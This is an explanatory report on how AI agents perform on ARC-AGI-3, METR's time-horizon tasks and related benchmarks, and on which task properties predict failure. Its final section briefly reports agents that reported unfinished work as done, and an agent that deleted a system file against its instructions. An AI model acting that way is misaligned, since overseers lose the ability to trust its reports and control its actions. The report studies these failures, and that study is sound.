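The human's figure is roughly the median among people who finished the level. ARC Prize caps the ratio at 1.15 so that one lucky shortcut can't dominate the result. The second level counts twice as much as the first, the third counts three times as much, and so on.

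Suppose an agent matches the human on the first two levels of a six-level game, takes twice as many actions on the third and gets stuck on the fourth. Its level scores are 1, 1, 0.25, 0, 0 and 0. The weighted total is 1 + 2 + 0.75 = 3.75 out of a possible 21, or 18%. An agent that finished all six levels with twice the human's actions would score only 25%, so a low score can mean an agent is slow rather than stuck.

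Scores below 1% mean that the agent made almost no progress. ARC Prize stops an agent once it has used five times as many actions on a level as the human did. An agent that finished only the first level of every six-level game, just within that limit, would score 0.19%.

### From below 1% to 100%

StochasticGoose, which won a small competition before the launch, was closer to a deep RL agent than to a language model. It was a neural network that learned by reinforcement which actions were likely to change the screen. It scored 12.58% on three hidden games, using about 256,000 actions. The best entry that used a language model scored 8.04% with about 12,000 actions. ARC Prize found that random search could beat some of these early games, and it set out to make later games harder to beat this way.

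Under its testing policy, ARC Prize now tests language models with two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model has no tools and carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own software to preserve the model's private reasoning between moves and to summarise the history when it gets long.

The next table combines ARC Prize's list of results with its posts on individual models. The Standard scores for the last models come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

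| Date (2026) | Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | |
| Spring | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% | |
| Before July | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.95% |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
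| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | | 99.1% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize's list doesn't show which harness produced each score. But Faisal reports that Fable 5.2's 81.2% is the highest score on the Standard harness, so any higher score must come from the Provider Adapter.

Comparing scores across the columns exaggerates the progress made in the autumn. OpenAI's Astra models appear to rise from 63% in September to 100% in November, but GPT-6 Astra already scored 99.95% with the Provider Adapter. With the Standard harness, the newer model scored less than eight points higher.

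The Standard harness also changed during this period. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* announced a new prompt that explicitly invites the model to carry notes forward. ARC Prize didn't retest the six earlier models, because that would have cost about $40,000. The new prompt may therefore explain some of the rise between spring and summer.

### Why the spring models failed

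ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* draws on 160 recordings of the two models' games and reasoning. ARC Prize wrote a correct strategy for each game, had coding agents compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand.

The most common problem was that models identified an action's effect but not its purpose. In a game called cd82, Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth step that one key rotated a container, and by its sixth it had observed another key pour paint. It never combined the two actions to reproduce the picture in the corner of the screen, and it scored zero.

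The models also mistook new games for old ones. GPT-5.5 treated ls20 as a version of Breakout and wasted its actions testing that idea. Misleading names had a similar effect in Austin and colleagues' bandit test.

Even winning a level could mislead a model. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of ka59 in 37 actions while acting on the false assumption that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, but Opus kept clicking on the targets. Unlike DQN in Montezuma's Revenge, Opus did get a reward, but it learned the wrong thing from it, much as A2C learned a pointless habit in Invest.

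Opus tended to settle on a false theory and act on it confidently, while GPT-5.5 was more likely to produce the right theory but didn't commit to it. In ar25, GPT-5.5 identified that objects moved as mirror images, then went through explanations based on Tetris, Frogger, Pong and Tower of Hanoi. ARC Prize had to study GPT-5.5 in a separate set-up because its reasoning wasn't visible in the official test.

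### Forgetting between moves

Some of the confusion may have come from the harness. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its earlier moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters, which is only about 40 screens at one character per cell.

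OpenAI preserved the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of dropping them. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text. The games' sparse rewards and hidden rules had not changed. In effect, the official harness had made the games partially observable in a new way, by hiding the agent's own conclusions from it. GPT-5.5's tendency to reopen settled questions is consistent with this loss of information, though OpenAI examined only the later model.

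OpenAI had an interest in showing its model in a better light, but ARC Prize's own tests of the next model found a larger effect. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for different amounts of reasoning:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

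More reasoning generally helped when the model had to manage its own notes and made almost no difference when the software managed memory for it. The Provider Adapter also helped with reasoning set to "none", when there should have been little private reasoning to preserve, so keeping a usable history of the game was probably important as well. Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences mean little.

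Other harnesses added tools. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) describes one in which the agent writes Python code to model the game and stores what it learns in a memory system. With it, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 85.1% on the public games, compared with 13.3% in ARC Prize's test. *Schema* (2026) reports that scores rose from 1.2–20.2% to 86.1–99.2%, depending on the model, when agents wrote each game's rules as an executable program.

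These gains are harder to interpret because anyone can study the public games. ARC Prize showed this by releasing a program that replays human moves and scores 100% on them. Even a legitimate harness may suit some games better than others. One built at Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another.

### Better models, or more practice?

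Better memory doesn't explain all of the improvement, since scores also rose a long way within the Standard harness. Two weeks after GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 scored nearly four times as high. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Opus 5 finished five public games that no model had beaten before. ARC Prize attributed the lead to stronger logical reasoning, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. The two models may not have been tested on equal terms, though. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize tested OpenAI's model through an older interface that lacked some features.

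GPT-6 Astra was much better than the spring models at turning observations into rules. It invented a compact notation for recording details such as the player's position, the direction the player faced and whether the player was carrying anything. In a separate test with a code interpreter, it wrote small programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it started with a route finder, added rules for combat and moving patrols, and wrote another program to check its predictions against the screen. The spring models' most common failure had been the lack of a working model of the game.

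It is unclear how the developers trained these abilities. *ARC-AGI-3* warns that a laboratory could raise its score by training on many imitation games. ARC Prize believes something like this happened with its two earlier benchmarks, whether deliberately or not. Google's Gemini 3 used the correct colour code for those benchmarks' puzzles in its reasoning, although the prompt hadn't mentioned the code.

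*Schema* adds that models whose training data ended before the release of ARC-AGI-3 reached at most 30% in the basic harness. Later models may have learned from the public games, from imitations or from discussion of both. Memorising the public games wouldn't have been enough, because ARC Prize keeps the other 110 private, but practice on similar games might have helped. None of this evidence shows whether later models did better because of such practice or because their reasoning improved more generally.

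### Models that still fail

The best models approached 100%, but several smaller ones were still below 6%. The table compares them with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and includes their scores on ARC-AGI-2, an older set of static puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few worked examples, so the solver has to infer a rule but doesn't have to explore.

| Model | Listed in 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
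| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | September | 83.9% | 72.4% |
| Inkling 2 Small | November | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | October | 78.1% | 5.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | October | 61.3% | 2.8% |

Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small are almost equally good at the static puzzles but 70 points apart on the games. A model that can infer a rule from given examples evidently can't always find the examples itself. Some of the gap could also come from differences between the models' harnesses, which ARC Prize's list doesn't show.

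An experiment by the software company Agno suggests that weaker models have more trouble discovering the rules than using them. *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) describes a system in which agents learn from each other's play. Agno reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.15 out of 100 when it started without help. Gemini 3.7 Flash, a cheaper model, scored 88.78 and 96.42 in two runs that began with manuals GPT-5.6 had written. DeepSeek V4 Flash had reached only 50.10 with such help when its run stopped. The ten listed runs don't include Gemini without a manual, so they can't show how much the manuals helped.

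A modest model can also discover rules if the software around it is good. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, built an agent on an open model that ran on one graphics card without internet access. The agent tested ideas with short bursts of actions and kept files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable programs. It scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard. One of Frieder's two selected submissions used extra reinforcement learning, but none of the agents trained on the test games. Frieder credits the result to many complementary choices.

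### Pokémon, Slay the Spire and NetHack

GPT-5.6 Sol's poor result on ARC-AGI-3 surprised OpenAI partly because the model had already finished the adventure game Pokémon FireRed using only what it could see on the screen. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* notes that Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5 had also finished the game this way. Pokémon takes most people tens of hours to finish, while people who finished an ARC-AGI-3 game typically took about eight minutes. Length therefore didn't predict which would be harder for GPT-5.6 Sol in the official harness.

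One likely reason is familiarity. FireRed came out in 2004, and players have written many guides to its map, battles and puzzles. A model trained on some of them doesn't have to discover the rules. The harnesses also differed, so familiarity may not explain the whole contrast.

Slay the Spire, a card game that GPT-5.6 Sol has also beaten, comes closer to testing delayed danger. The player builds a deck over a long climb, one defeat ends the attempt, and a bad choice of cards early on may not cause a defeat until much later. OpenAI also cites a win in a randomised daily challenge in the sequel. The sequel came out after the model's training data ended, so the model couldn't have memorised a guide to it, though much of what it knew about the first game would still apply. These single wins don't show how often the model loses. In Baba Is You, where the player changes the rules by pushing words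 around, OpenAI reports only that the model beat the first stages.

Familiarity with a game isn't always enough to win it. NetHack has hidden information and permanent death, and players have documented its rules for decades, yet Matthews and colleagues knew of no AI that had won it by April 2026. The successes in Pokémon and Slay the Spire came later, so this doesn't establish whether the newest models would still fail at NetHack.

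### How long did the properties predict failure?

Every leading model scored below 1% at launch on ARC Prize's games, which have sparse rewards and hidden rules. ARC Prize had screened the games with people and random play instead of picking the ones that language models failed, so the low scores suggested that these properties predict failure well. But all 135 games share these properties, so they can't predict which games a model will fail, and the scores can't show which property is to blame. OpenAI's experiment is more informative because it kept the games and the model the same. Improving the agent's memory tripled the score, which showed that hidden rules had been hard partly because the agent kept losing what it had learned.

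The prediction also didn't hold for long. In Atari, five years passed between DQN's failure on the sparse-reward games and the first agent to beat the human score on all of them. GPT-6 Astra reached 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3 a little over five months after the benchmark's release. The games' properties hadn't changed, and they still predicted failure for smaller models.

ARC Prize had also forecast, more specifically, that even an agent able to finish the games would need many more actions than a person to explore them. At maximum effort with the Provider Adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize now describes the pattern as nearly all or nothing, with leading models playing about as efficiently as people once they understand a game. It also notes that these games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike much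 real work.

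## Which properties of real tasks predict agent failure?

A game's length was a poor predictor of where deep RL agents would fail. Task length predicts failure much better for language-model agents that do software work, provided it is measured by how long the task takes a person and not by the number of steps. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* compared these times with the tested models' average success rates on 170 tasks and found that length explained about 80% of the variation in success.

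Part of that success comes from the range of the tasks, which take a person from a second or two to 30 hours. Almost any measure of difficulty would separate the shortest tasks from the longest. Human time also depends on both the number of steps and how hard each step is, so it already includes some of the difficulty that a forecaster wants to predict.

### The time horizon formula

METR's shortest tasks are single decisions, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password. The longer ones include eight-hour projects, such as making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks, and METR averaged the times of those who succeeded. It then ran each AI agent about eight times on every task and fitted a curve to the results:

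P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and h is the agent's 50% time horizon, the task length at which the formula gives a 50% chance of success. The slope, β, controls how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. With a two-hour horizon and a slope of 1, an agent has an 80% chance on a 30-minute task and a 20% chance on an eight-hour task.

By this measure, GPT-2 (2019) had a horizon of two seconds, and o3 (2025) had a horizon of 110 minutes. The horizon doubled about every seven months over that period. In March 2026, METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, then the leader, at just under 12 hours.

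METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against reading these figures as the time an agent can work on its own, since agents usually finish a task several times faster than a person would. Stringing short tasks together also doesn't make a long task. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems still count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could solve them at the same time.

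The best models are now almost too capable for METR's test to measure. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The test has only about 230 tasks, and none takes a person more than 30 hours.

### A constant chance of failure

The philosopher Toby Ord has proposed a simpler model. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured in human time, just as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in every minute. Its success rate then has a half-life:

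P(success) = 0.5^(t / h)

An agent that completes two-hour tasks half the time would complete four-hour tasks a quarter of the time and six-hour tasks an eighth of the time. The next table compares this model with METR's formula for an agent with a two-hour horizon. METR's figures imply a slope of roughly 0.6 for Opus 4.6.

| Human time | METR's formula, slope 1 | METR's formula, slope 0.6 | Constant failure rate |
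|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 80% | 70% | 84% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 20% | 30% | 6% |
| 32 hours | 6% | 16% | 0.002% |

The models differ most on very long tasks, where there is the least data to choose between them, but shorter tasks also provide a test of Ord's model. It assumes a constant failure rate, which would make an agent's 80% horizon (the length of task it completes 80% of the time) about a third of its 50% horizon. In METR's 2025 results, the 80% horizon was only a quarter to a sixth of the 50% horizon, and for Opus 4.6 it was about a tenth. Agents fail too often on short tasks, or too rarely on long ones, for a constant rate to fit well.

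METR has also tried a more flexible curve, the Weibull, which statisticians use to model survival times:

P(success) = exp(−(t / λ)^k)

The parameter λ sets the time scale. Ord's model is the special case where k is 1 and the failure rate is constant. A smaller k means the failure rate falls as a task goes on. The Weibull curve predicted results on held-out groups of tasks about as well as METR's standard formula. For Opus 4.6, the fitted horizons imply a k of about 0.5, or about 0.7 after a rough correction for errors in the task lengths. So measurement error may explain some of the departure from a constant rate, though probably not all of it.

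A falling failure rate can come from mixing easier and harder tasks, each with a constant failure rate, even if agents don't get more reliable as they work. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on half of all tasks and eight hours on the other half. Its overall 50% horizon is about an hour and a half. A single constant failure rate with that horizon would give it a 2.5% chance on an eight-hour task, but it would actually succeed 25% of the time, because it can still do half of the easier tasks.

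### Tasks of the same length

Real tasks of similar length differ in how reliably an agent solves them. METR examined GPT-5's results on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, a range that includes the model's time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5 always solved about a third of them, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest.

If only length mattered, nearly all of these tasks would have had mixed results, because an agent with a 50% chance on every attempt would get the same result six times in a row on only 3% of tasks. But for two-thirds of the tasks near GPT-5's horizon, the outcome depended on something about the task other than its length. A 50% time horizon therefore describes a set of tasks much better than it describes any one task.

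Different models seem to have trouble with many of the same tasks. METR calculated how far each model's success rate on a task was above or below what the task's length predicted. Between pairs of models, these differences had an average correlation of 0.38. So some tasks are harder for AI models in general than their length suggests, and a forecaster who could identify what those tasks have in common would make better predictions.

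### How reliable are the hours?

The time horizon of a single model can change a great deal with the method of analysis. METR recalculated Opus 4.6's horizons in several ways:

| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 hours | About 1 hour 10 minutes |
| Count all attempts at tasks under 15 minutes as successes | 9 hours | Over 2 hours |
| Leave out the published tasks | 7 hours 11 minutes | About 50 minutes |
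| Correct for errors in task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes | 1 hour 16 minutes |
| Leave out the published tasks and correct for errors | 5 hours 20 minutes | About 1 hour |

The second row is the strangest, because a better record lowers the model's 50% horizon. Without the few failures on very easy tasks, the fitted curve is steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

The drop in the third row comes mostly from a handful of machine-learning research tasks that take a person eight hours. Opus 4.6 did far better on them than its predecessor. METR has published these tasks, so the model could have been trained on them, but Anthropic told METR that it wasn't, and Opus 4.6 also does well on similar tasks elsewhere. METR concluded that a few tasks can have a large effect on the result.

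The task lengths are approximate. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. When nobody has completed a task under timed conditions, researchers estimate its length, and 80% of those estimates fall within a factor of four. Some of the longest tasks likely only look long because of these errors, which would make the best models' horizons too high. The correction in the table is very uncertain, and METR considers the choice of tasks a bigger problem than any of these calculations.

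METR's measure of task length also depends on whose time it uses. In a small experiment, METR gave three models real jobs from one of its own software projects. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long on these jobs as the project's maintainers. Writing simple comments in ten files took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 93, and the models never completed it in about 30 attempts. Based on the maintainer's time, it should have been easy for them. Overall, the contractors' times matched the models' success rates better than the maintainers' times did. METR therefore compares its two-hour tasks to two hours of work by a new hire or a freelancer, not by someone who already knows the project.

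The same problem affects comparisons between benchmarks. For SWE-bench Verified, annotators estimated how long each bug would take an engineer who had already spent a few hours with the code. METR's contractors tried four bugs from the "under 15 minutes" group and took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Based on the annotators' estimates, Claude 3 Opus had a time horizon of under a minute, compared with six minutes on METR's own tasks.

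Human times are also averaged only over the people who succeeded, so they understate the difficulty of tasks that many professionals fail. On many of the longer tasks, fewer than half of the attempts succeeded. When METR applied its formula to the contractors, it got a horizon of about an hour and a half, although it had paid them for up to eight hours per task. METR thinks that figure is too low, because its payment scheme gave people a reason to abandon hard tasks early.

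### Sixteen kinds of messiness

METR created its messiness score to measure some of what a task's length doesn't capture. Two contractors and a researcher labelled each task for 16 factors, and each factor that applied added one point. Several of the factors resemble game properties that researchers blamed for deep RL's failures, although METR didn't design the list around video games. The last column gives the closest match.

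| Factor | When it applies | Closest game property |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversible mistakes | A fairly weak professional would probably have at least a one in five chance of permanently lowering the possible score in the first half of the work | Delayed danger |
| Hard to reset | The agent can't easily return to the starting point | Delayed danger |
| Limited resources | The agent has to ration something, such as a fixed number of guesses | Delayed danger |
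| No means of checking | The task provides no way to check an answer along the way | Sparse reward |
| Unclear causes | It is hard to tell whether the agent's own actions caused an effect | Delayed reward |
| Information seeking | The agent has to find out things it couldn't know beforehand | Partial observability |
| Unstated scoring | The agent has to choose without knowing exactly what earns points | Partial observability |
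| Changing environment | Important things change even if the agent does nothing | Partial observability, if the changes are out of sight |
| Novel situation | An unusual constraint causes much of the difficulty | None, though ARC-AGI-3 was built on novelty |
| Opponents | Other agents or programs exploit weak play | None |
| Real-time coordination | The agent works with others or manages several processes at once | None |
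| Unstated purpose | A result can meet the written conditions and still be useless, and the scoring checks for this | None |
| Human grading | A program can't do all of the scoring | None |
| Real-life source | The task represents a real problem that nobody has simplified | None |
| Self-modification | The agent has to change its own code or build itself a tool | None |
| Self-improvement | The agent has to make itself better at a wide range of tasks | None |

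The game properties match these task properties only loosely. METR's factor for irreversible mistakes, for example, applies equally whether the harm is obvious immediately or shows up later.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports an average messiness score of 3.2. The success rate fell by about 8 percentage points for each extra messiness factor, so a task with three more factors than average would have about a 36% chance of success if its length alone suggested 60%. Messiness explained about a quarter of the variation that remained after accounting for length (an R² of 0.25), so it helps predict failure, but most of that variation has some other cause.

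There are good reasons not to apply the 8-point rule to ordinary work. METR's tasks all scored 8 or less, but it estimates that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. At a score of 12, the rule would put the success rate about 70 points below that of an average task, which would often make it negative. METR also chose factors that it expected to make tasks harder for the models of the time. It acknowledges that this probably exaggerates the effect, and that the score may work less well for much older or newer models.

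The biggest limitation is that METR reports only the effect of the total score, so we can't tell which factors are better predictors. A fixed number of guesses and a human grader each add one point, though one may matter a great deal and the other not at all. The same problem arose with Atari, where the broad label "hard to explore" soon became less useful than the narrower "sparse reward".

METR's reading of the agents' transcripts suggests that agents did poorly when they couldn't easily check their work. Two of the hardest tasks for their length combined information seeking with limited resources. Agents had to work out a hidden mathematical function, and each test of it used up some of those resources. Agents also tended not to look for information they needed. In one task, the instructions mentioned a document explaining how to use some software, but agents usually guessed the commands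 and read the document only after an error.

These observations come from models released by early 2025, and at least one of the failures has since disappeared. Opus 4.5 never solved one published version of the hidden-function task, but Opus 4.6 solved it in 83% of attempts.

### Scrambled file names

METR also made a messier version of one task. The original asked a question about "the AR report", and the answer was in one of many files in nested folders. In the messier version, METR replaced the folder names with random numbers and gave the files meaningless names such as "final". It also removed the report's name from the question and told the agent only that the answer was somewhere in the folders.

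| Version | Average time for people | o1's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 24 minutes | 34% |
| Scrambled | 53 minutes | 50% |

The changes more than doubled the time people needed, so METR's formula would have predicted a lower success rate for o1. With a slope of 1, the rate should have fallen from 34% to about 19%, but it rose.

The original question called the file the "AR report", but its name was "ARA report", so o1 often searched for the exact wrong name, found nothing and guessed. When the question omitted the wrong name, o1 searched more broadly and found the right file more often. People benefited from the meaningful file names and apparently coped with the small error.

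The result shows how a change that makes work harder for people can make it easier for a model. A person who rates tasks for messiness may therefore be rating their difficulty for people. But METR ran only about a hundred attempts at one task, so chance may account for some of the rise. METR also changed the question and the file names together, so the result doesn't show that meaningless names help an agent.

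### Other kinds of work

METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. When METR estimated horizons in other fields, it found similar exponential growth but very different lengths. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. An agent can therefore have very different chances of success on two tasks that each take a person an hour if only one of them is programming. A forecaster can identify the type of work immediately, and it may matter more than any property on the messiness list.

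Whether an agent succeeds also depends on how its work is judged. METR's tasks have clear goals that a program can score, but METR later found that agents' performance drops substantially when reviewers judge the work as a whole. The same work can therefore count as a success or a failure depending on who checks it, so a forecaster needs to know which standard will apply.

### Predicting results on new coding tasks

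Messiness scores helped to explain results that METR already had, whereas Ge and colleagues predicted results on new coding tasks. Their formula sets a task's difficulty against the abilities of the model and the scaffold:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(difficulty − model ability − scaffold ability))

Language models rated each new task on scales of a few points, and a simple regression turned the ratings into an estimate of the task's difficulty. The ratings included how much specialised knowledge the task needs, how hard the solution is to check, how much of the code the agent must understand and whether a fix could cause damage elsewhere.

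The table shows how the AUROC changed as the raters saw more information about each task. SWE-bench Pro is a harder collection of bug fixes than SWE-bench Verified, GSO asks agents to make programs run faster, and Terminal-Bench consists of command-line tasks. The baseline uses only each agent's average success rate.

| Information used | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | GSO | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
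|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.718 | 0.656 | 0.718 | 0.732 |
| Problem statement | 0.786 | 0.718 | 0.710 | 0.789 |
| And the existing code | 0.797 | 0.735 | 0.713 | 0.796 |
| And the tests | 0.833 | 0.748 | 0.728 | 0.797 |
| And the correct solution | 0.845 | 0.750 | 0.774 | 0.799 |
| Best possible with this type of model | 0.945 | 0.918 | 0.916 | 0.932 |

The information most useful for predicting failure depended on the type of task. On Terminal-Bench, the problem statement provided nearly all the improvement over the baseline. On SWE-bench Verified, the tests added a good deal. On GSO, a description of the program to speed up was no better than the baseline, and the ratings helped noticeably only when the raters could see an expert's solution. The difficulty of a GSO task depends on how clever the speedup has to be, which is hard to know before somebody has found it.

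All of these predictions used results from other tasks in the same benchmark. When no results from a benchmark were used, the AUROC fell to 0.70 on SWE-bench Pro and 0.74 on GSO. Ge and colleagues recommend treating such predictions only as a coarse first estimate.

The results support using task properties in general more than they support any one property. Ge and colleagues tested the effect of removing whole sources of information, such as the tests, but not of removing a single rating. A task that is hard to check may be difficult mainly because it also needs specialised knowledge, and this experiment can't show which property is responsible. Length probably overlaps with the ratings as well. Ge and colleagues cite Liu and colleagues, who found that difficulty scores of this kind rise with the logarithm of the time a person needs.

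### Eighteen general scales

A larger study, *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026), used ratings that aren't specific to programming. It has 18 rubrics for what a question demands of whoever answers it. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover how unusual and how large the task is. Each runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more. A nineteenth measure, "unguessability", is how hard it is to get the answer by luck, as one can on a multiple-choice test.

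GPT-4o used these rubrics to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues collected the answers of 15 language models to these questions and trained a separate predictor for each model. The table shows the average AUROC of these predictors and of a language model that the researchers trained on the question text. The last figure in the right-hand column comes from the 2025 version of the study.

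| What was new to the predictor | 19 ratings | Trained language model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions only | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Whole tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Whole benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 |

The ratings did no better than the language model on familiar kinds of questions, but they did better on new kinds. The predicted probabilities were also close to the true success rates, with an average error of about 4 percentage points on new benchmarks.

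Zhou and colleagues' score of 0.75 is more impressive than a direct comparison with Ge and colleagues' figures suggests. Ge and colleagues' predictor ranked the results of many agents together, so knowing which agents were stronger improved its score. Zhou and colleagues made predictions for one model at a time, and in that setting a model's average success rate gives an AUROC of only 0.5.

In the 2025 version of the study, also titled *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) looked at which ratings mattered most. They shuffled one rating at a time among the questions and measured how much worse the predictions became. Six ratings stood out:

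- how far the model has to recognise what it does and doesn't know
- how hard the answer is to guess
- knowledge of mathematics and other formal sciences
- learning and using abstract concepts
- logical reasoning
- picking out the relevant information

These six alone gave an AUROC of 0.81 on new questions, 0.78 on new tasks and 0.74 on new benchmarks, almost as good as all 19. The ranking is less certain than the overall result. If two ratings usually rise together, shuffling one barely worsens the predictions because the other still carries the same information, so both can look unimportant. Size and unusualness were strongly correlated with other ratings and may have been ranked too low for this reason.

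Some of the predictive power came from size, unusualness and unguessability, which have little to do with thinking. On new benchmarks, a predictor that used only these three properties scored 0.74 for GPT-4o, compared with 0.83 for the full set, but only 0.60 for the reasoning model o1, compared with 0.71. A forecaster could therefore do fairly well on some models by noticing which questions were multiple choice, but this wouldn't help with real work, which rarely comes with a list of possible answers.

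The rubrics have an advantage over METR's factors and most of the Atari labels because they measure how much of an ability a task demands, not just whether a property applies. Zhou and colleagues describe a model that solved 90.5% of the problems in one mathematics benchmark and 13.3% in another. Both benchmarks are meant to test mathematical reasoning, but the first demands much less of it. A label such as "needs reasoning" or "has hidden information" would put the two in the same group.

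The study is weaker evidence about agents, because its models answered text questions and took no actions. Two of the six leading ratings, recognising what one doesn't know and picking out what is relevant, are close to partial observability. But a model that can find the relevant sentence in a question may still fail to look for a file that nobody has mentioned. The questions also contained no irreversible mistakes, late consequences or changing surroundings, so the study couldn't test whether these properties predict failure. METR's tasks did include some of them, but METR combined them with a dozen other factors into one total.

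## Where in a run do agents stall, and can it be seen coming?

A forecaster can rate a task's length, messiness or difficulty before an agent starts, but these ratings don't show when in a run the agent will get stuck, or whether someone watching could notice in time to step in. Researchers have to read the record of what the agent did to find that out.

### Five ways to get stuck

Stalls mostly take five forms. All but one of these examples come from *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a study of failed runs:

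- The agent repeats an action that has already failed. One web agent got an error page and then tried the same broken address twice more.
- The agent loses an early constraint. It has instructions to leave system files alone but later runs a script that deletes one, although the instruction is still in its transcript.
- The agent acts on an outdated picture of its environment. A page loads slowly, and the agent starts work on what it believes is one person's profile while another person's is still on the screen.
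- The agent gives up. In Naagarajan and Streif's customer-service tasks, agents often handed the customer to a human while the goal was still within reach.
- The agent submits without checking. One agent saved a list of files, saw nothing on the screen because the output had gone into the list, and answered that there were no files.

The most common type of failure has changed as models have improved. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR classified a random sample of failed runs from the November 2023 version of GPT-4 and from o1, which OpenAI released about a year later.

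| Type of failure | GPT-4 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating failed actions | 12 | 2 |
| Giving up too early | 8 | 16 |
| Faulty mental arithmetic or reasoning | 6 | 7 |
| Poor planning or choice of tool | 4 | 6 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 31 | 32 |

Repeated actions made up over a third of GPT-4's failures but only 2 of o1's 32. Giving up early rose from about a quarter of GPT-4's failures to half of o1's, partly because o1 had so few repeated-action failures that the other types made up a larger share. Without the repeated actions, giving up accounts for 8 of GPT-4's 19 remaining failures (42%) and 16 of o1's 30 (53%), a small difference in samples of this size. o1 had also solved more of the easier tasks, so its failures came from harder ones, and its higher share doesn't show that it gave up more readily on any given task.

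The best models now rarely stall on short, routine work. Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) tested agents on 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint, which the agents saw only as screenshots. The best models scored 98%. They lost points mostly by misreading a value on the screen, and they usually reported the work as done anyway. Of the five forms, submitting without checking best describes these errors.

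### Making the same tasks longer

Wang and colleagues tested what happens when a task gets longer but stays the same kind of task. Their benchmark, HORIZON, measures a task's length by the fewest actions an ideal agent would need, so an agent's wasted steps don't count. They lengthened operating-system and database tasks by inserting necessary steps, such as a permission check or an extra filter, and web and robot tasks by joining several into one.

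They collected 3,132 runs, of which 1,995 failed. The agents used GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, both of which were well behind the best models by April 2026, when the study came out. Success fell as tasks got longer in all four domains, usually with a sharp drop at some point. Web agents collapsed after only a few additions, while operating-system and database agents held up for longer. The steepest fall came in the robot tasks, where a simulated pair of arms had to move coloured cubes:

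| Length of robot task | GPT-5 variants | Claude 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Second level | 0.41 | 0.26 |
| Third level | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Longest | 0.07 | 0.04 |

Success fell so steeply that the subtasks evidently interfered with each other. If they were independent, an agent that completes one subtask 93% of the time would complete four about three-quarters of the time. In one run, for example, the agent tried to pick up a second cube while the same gripper was still holding the first.

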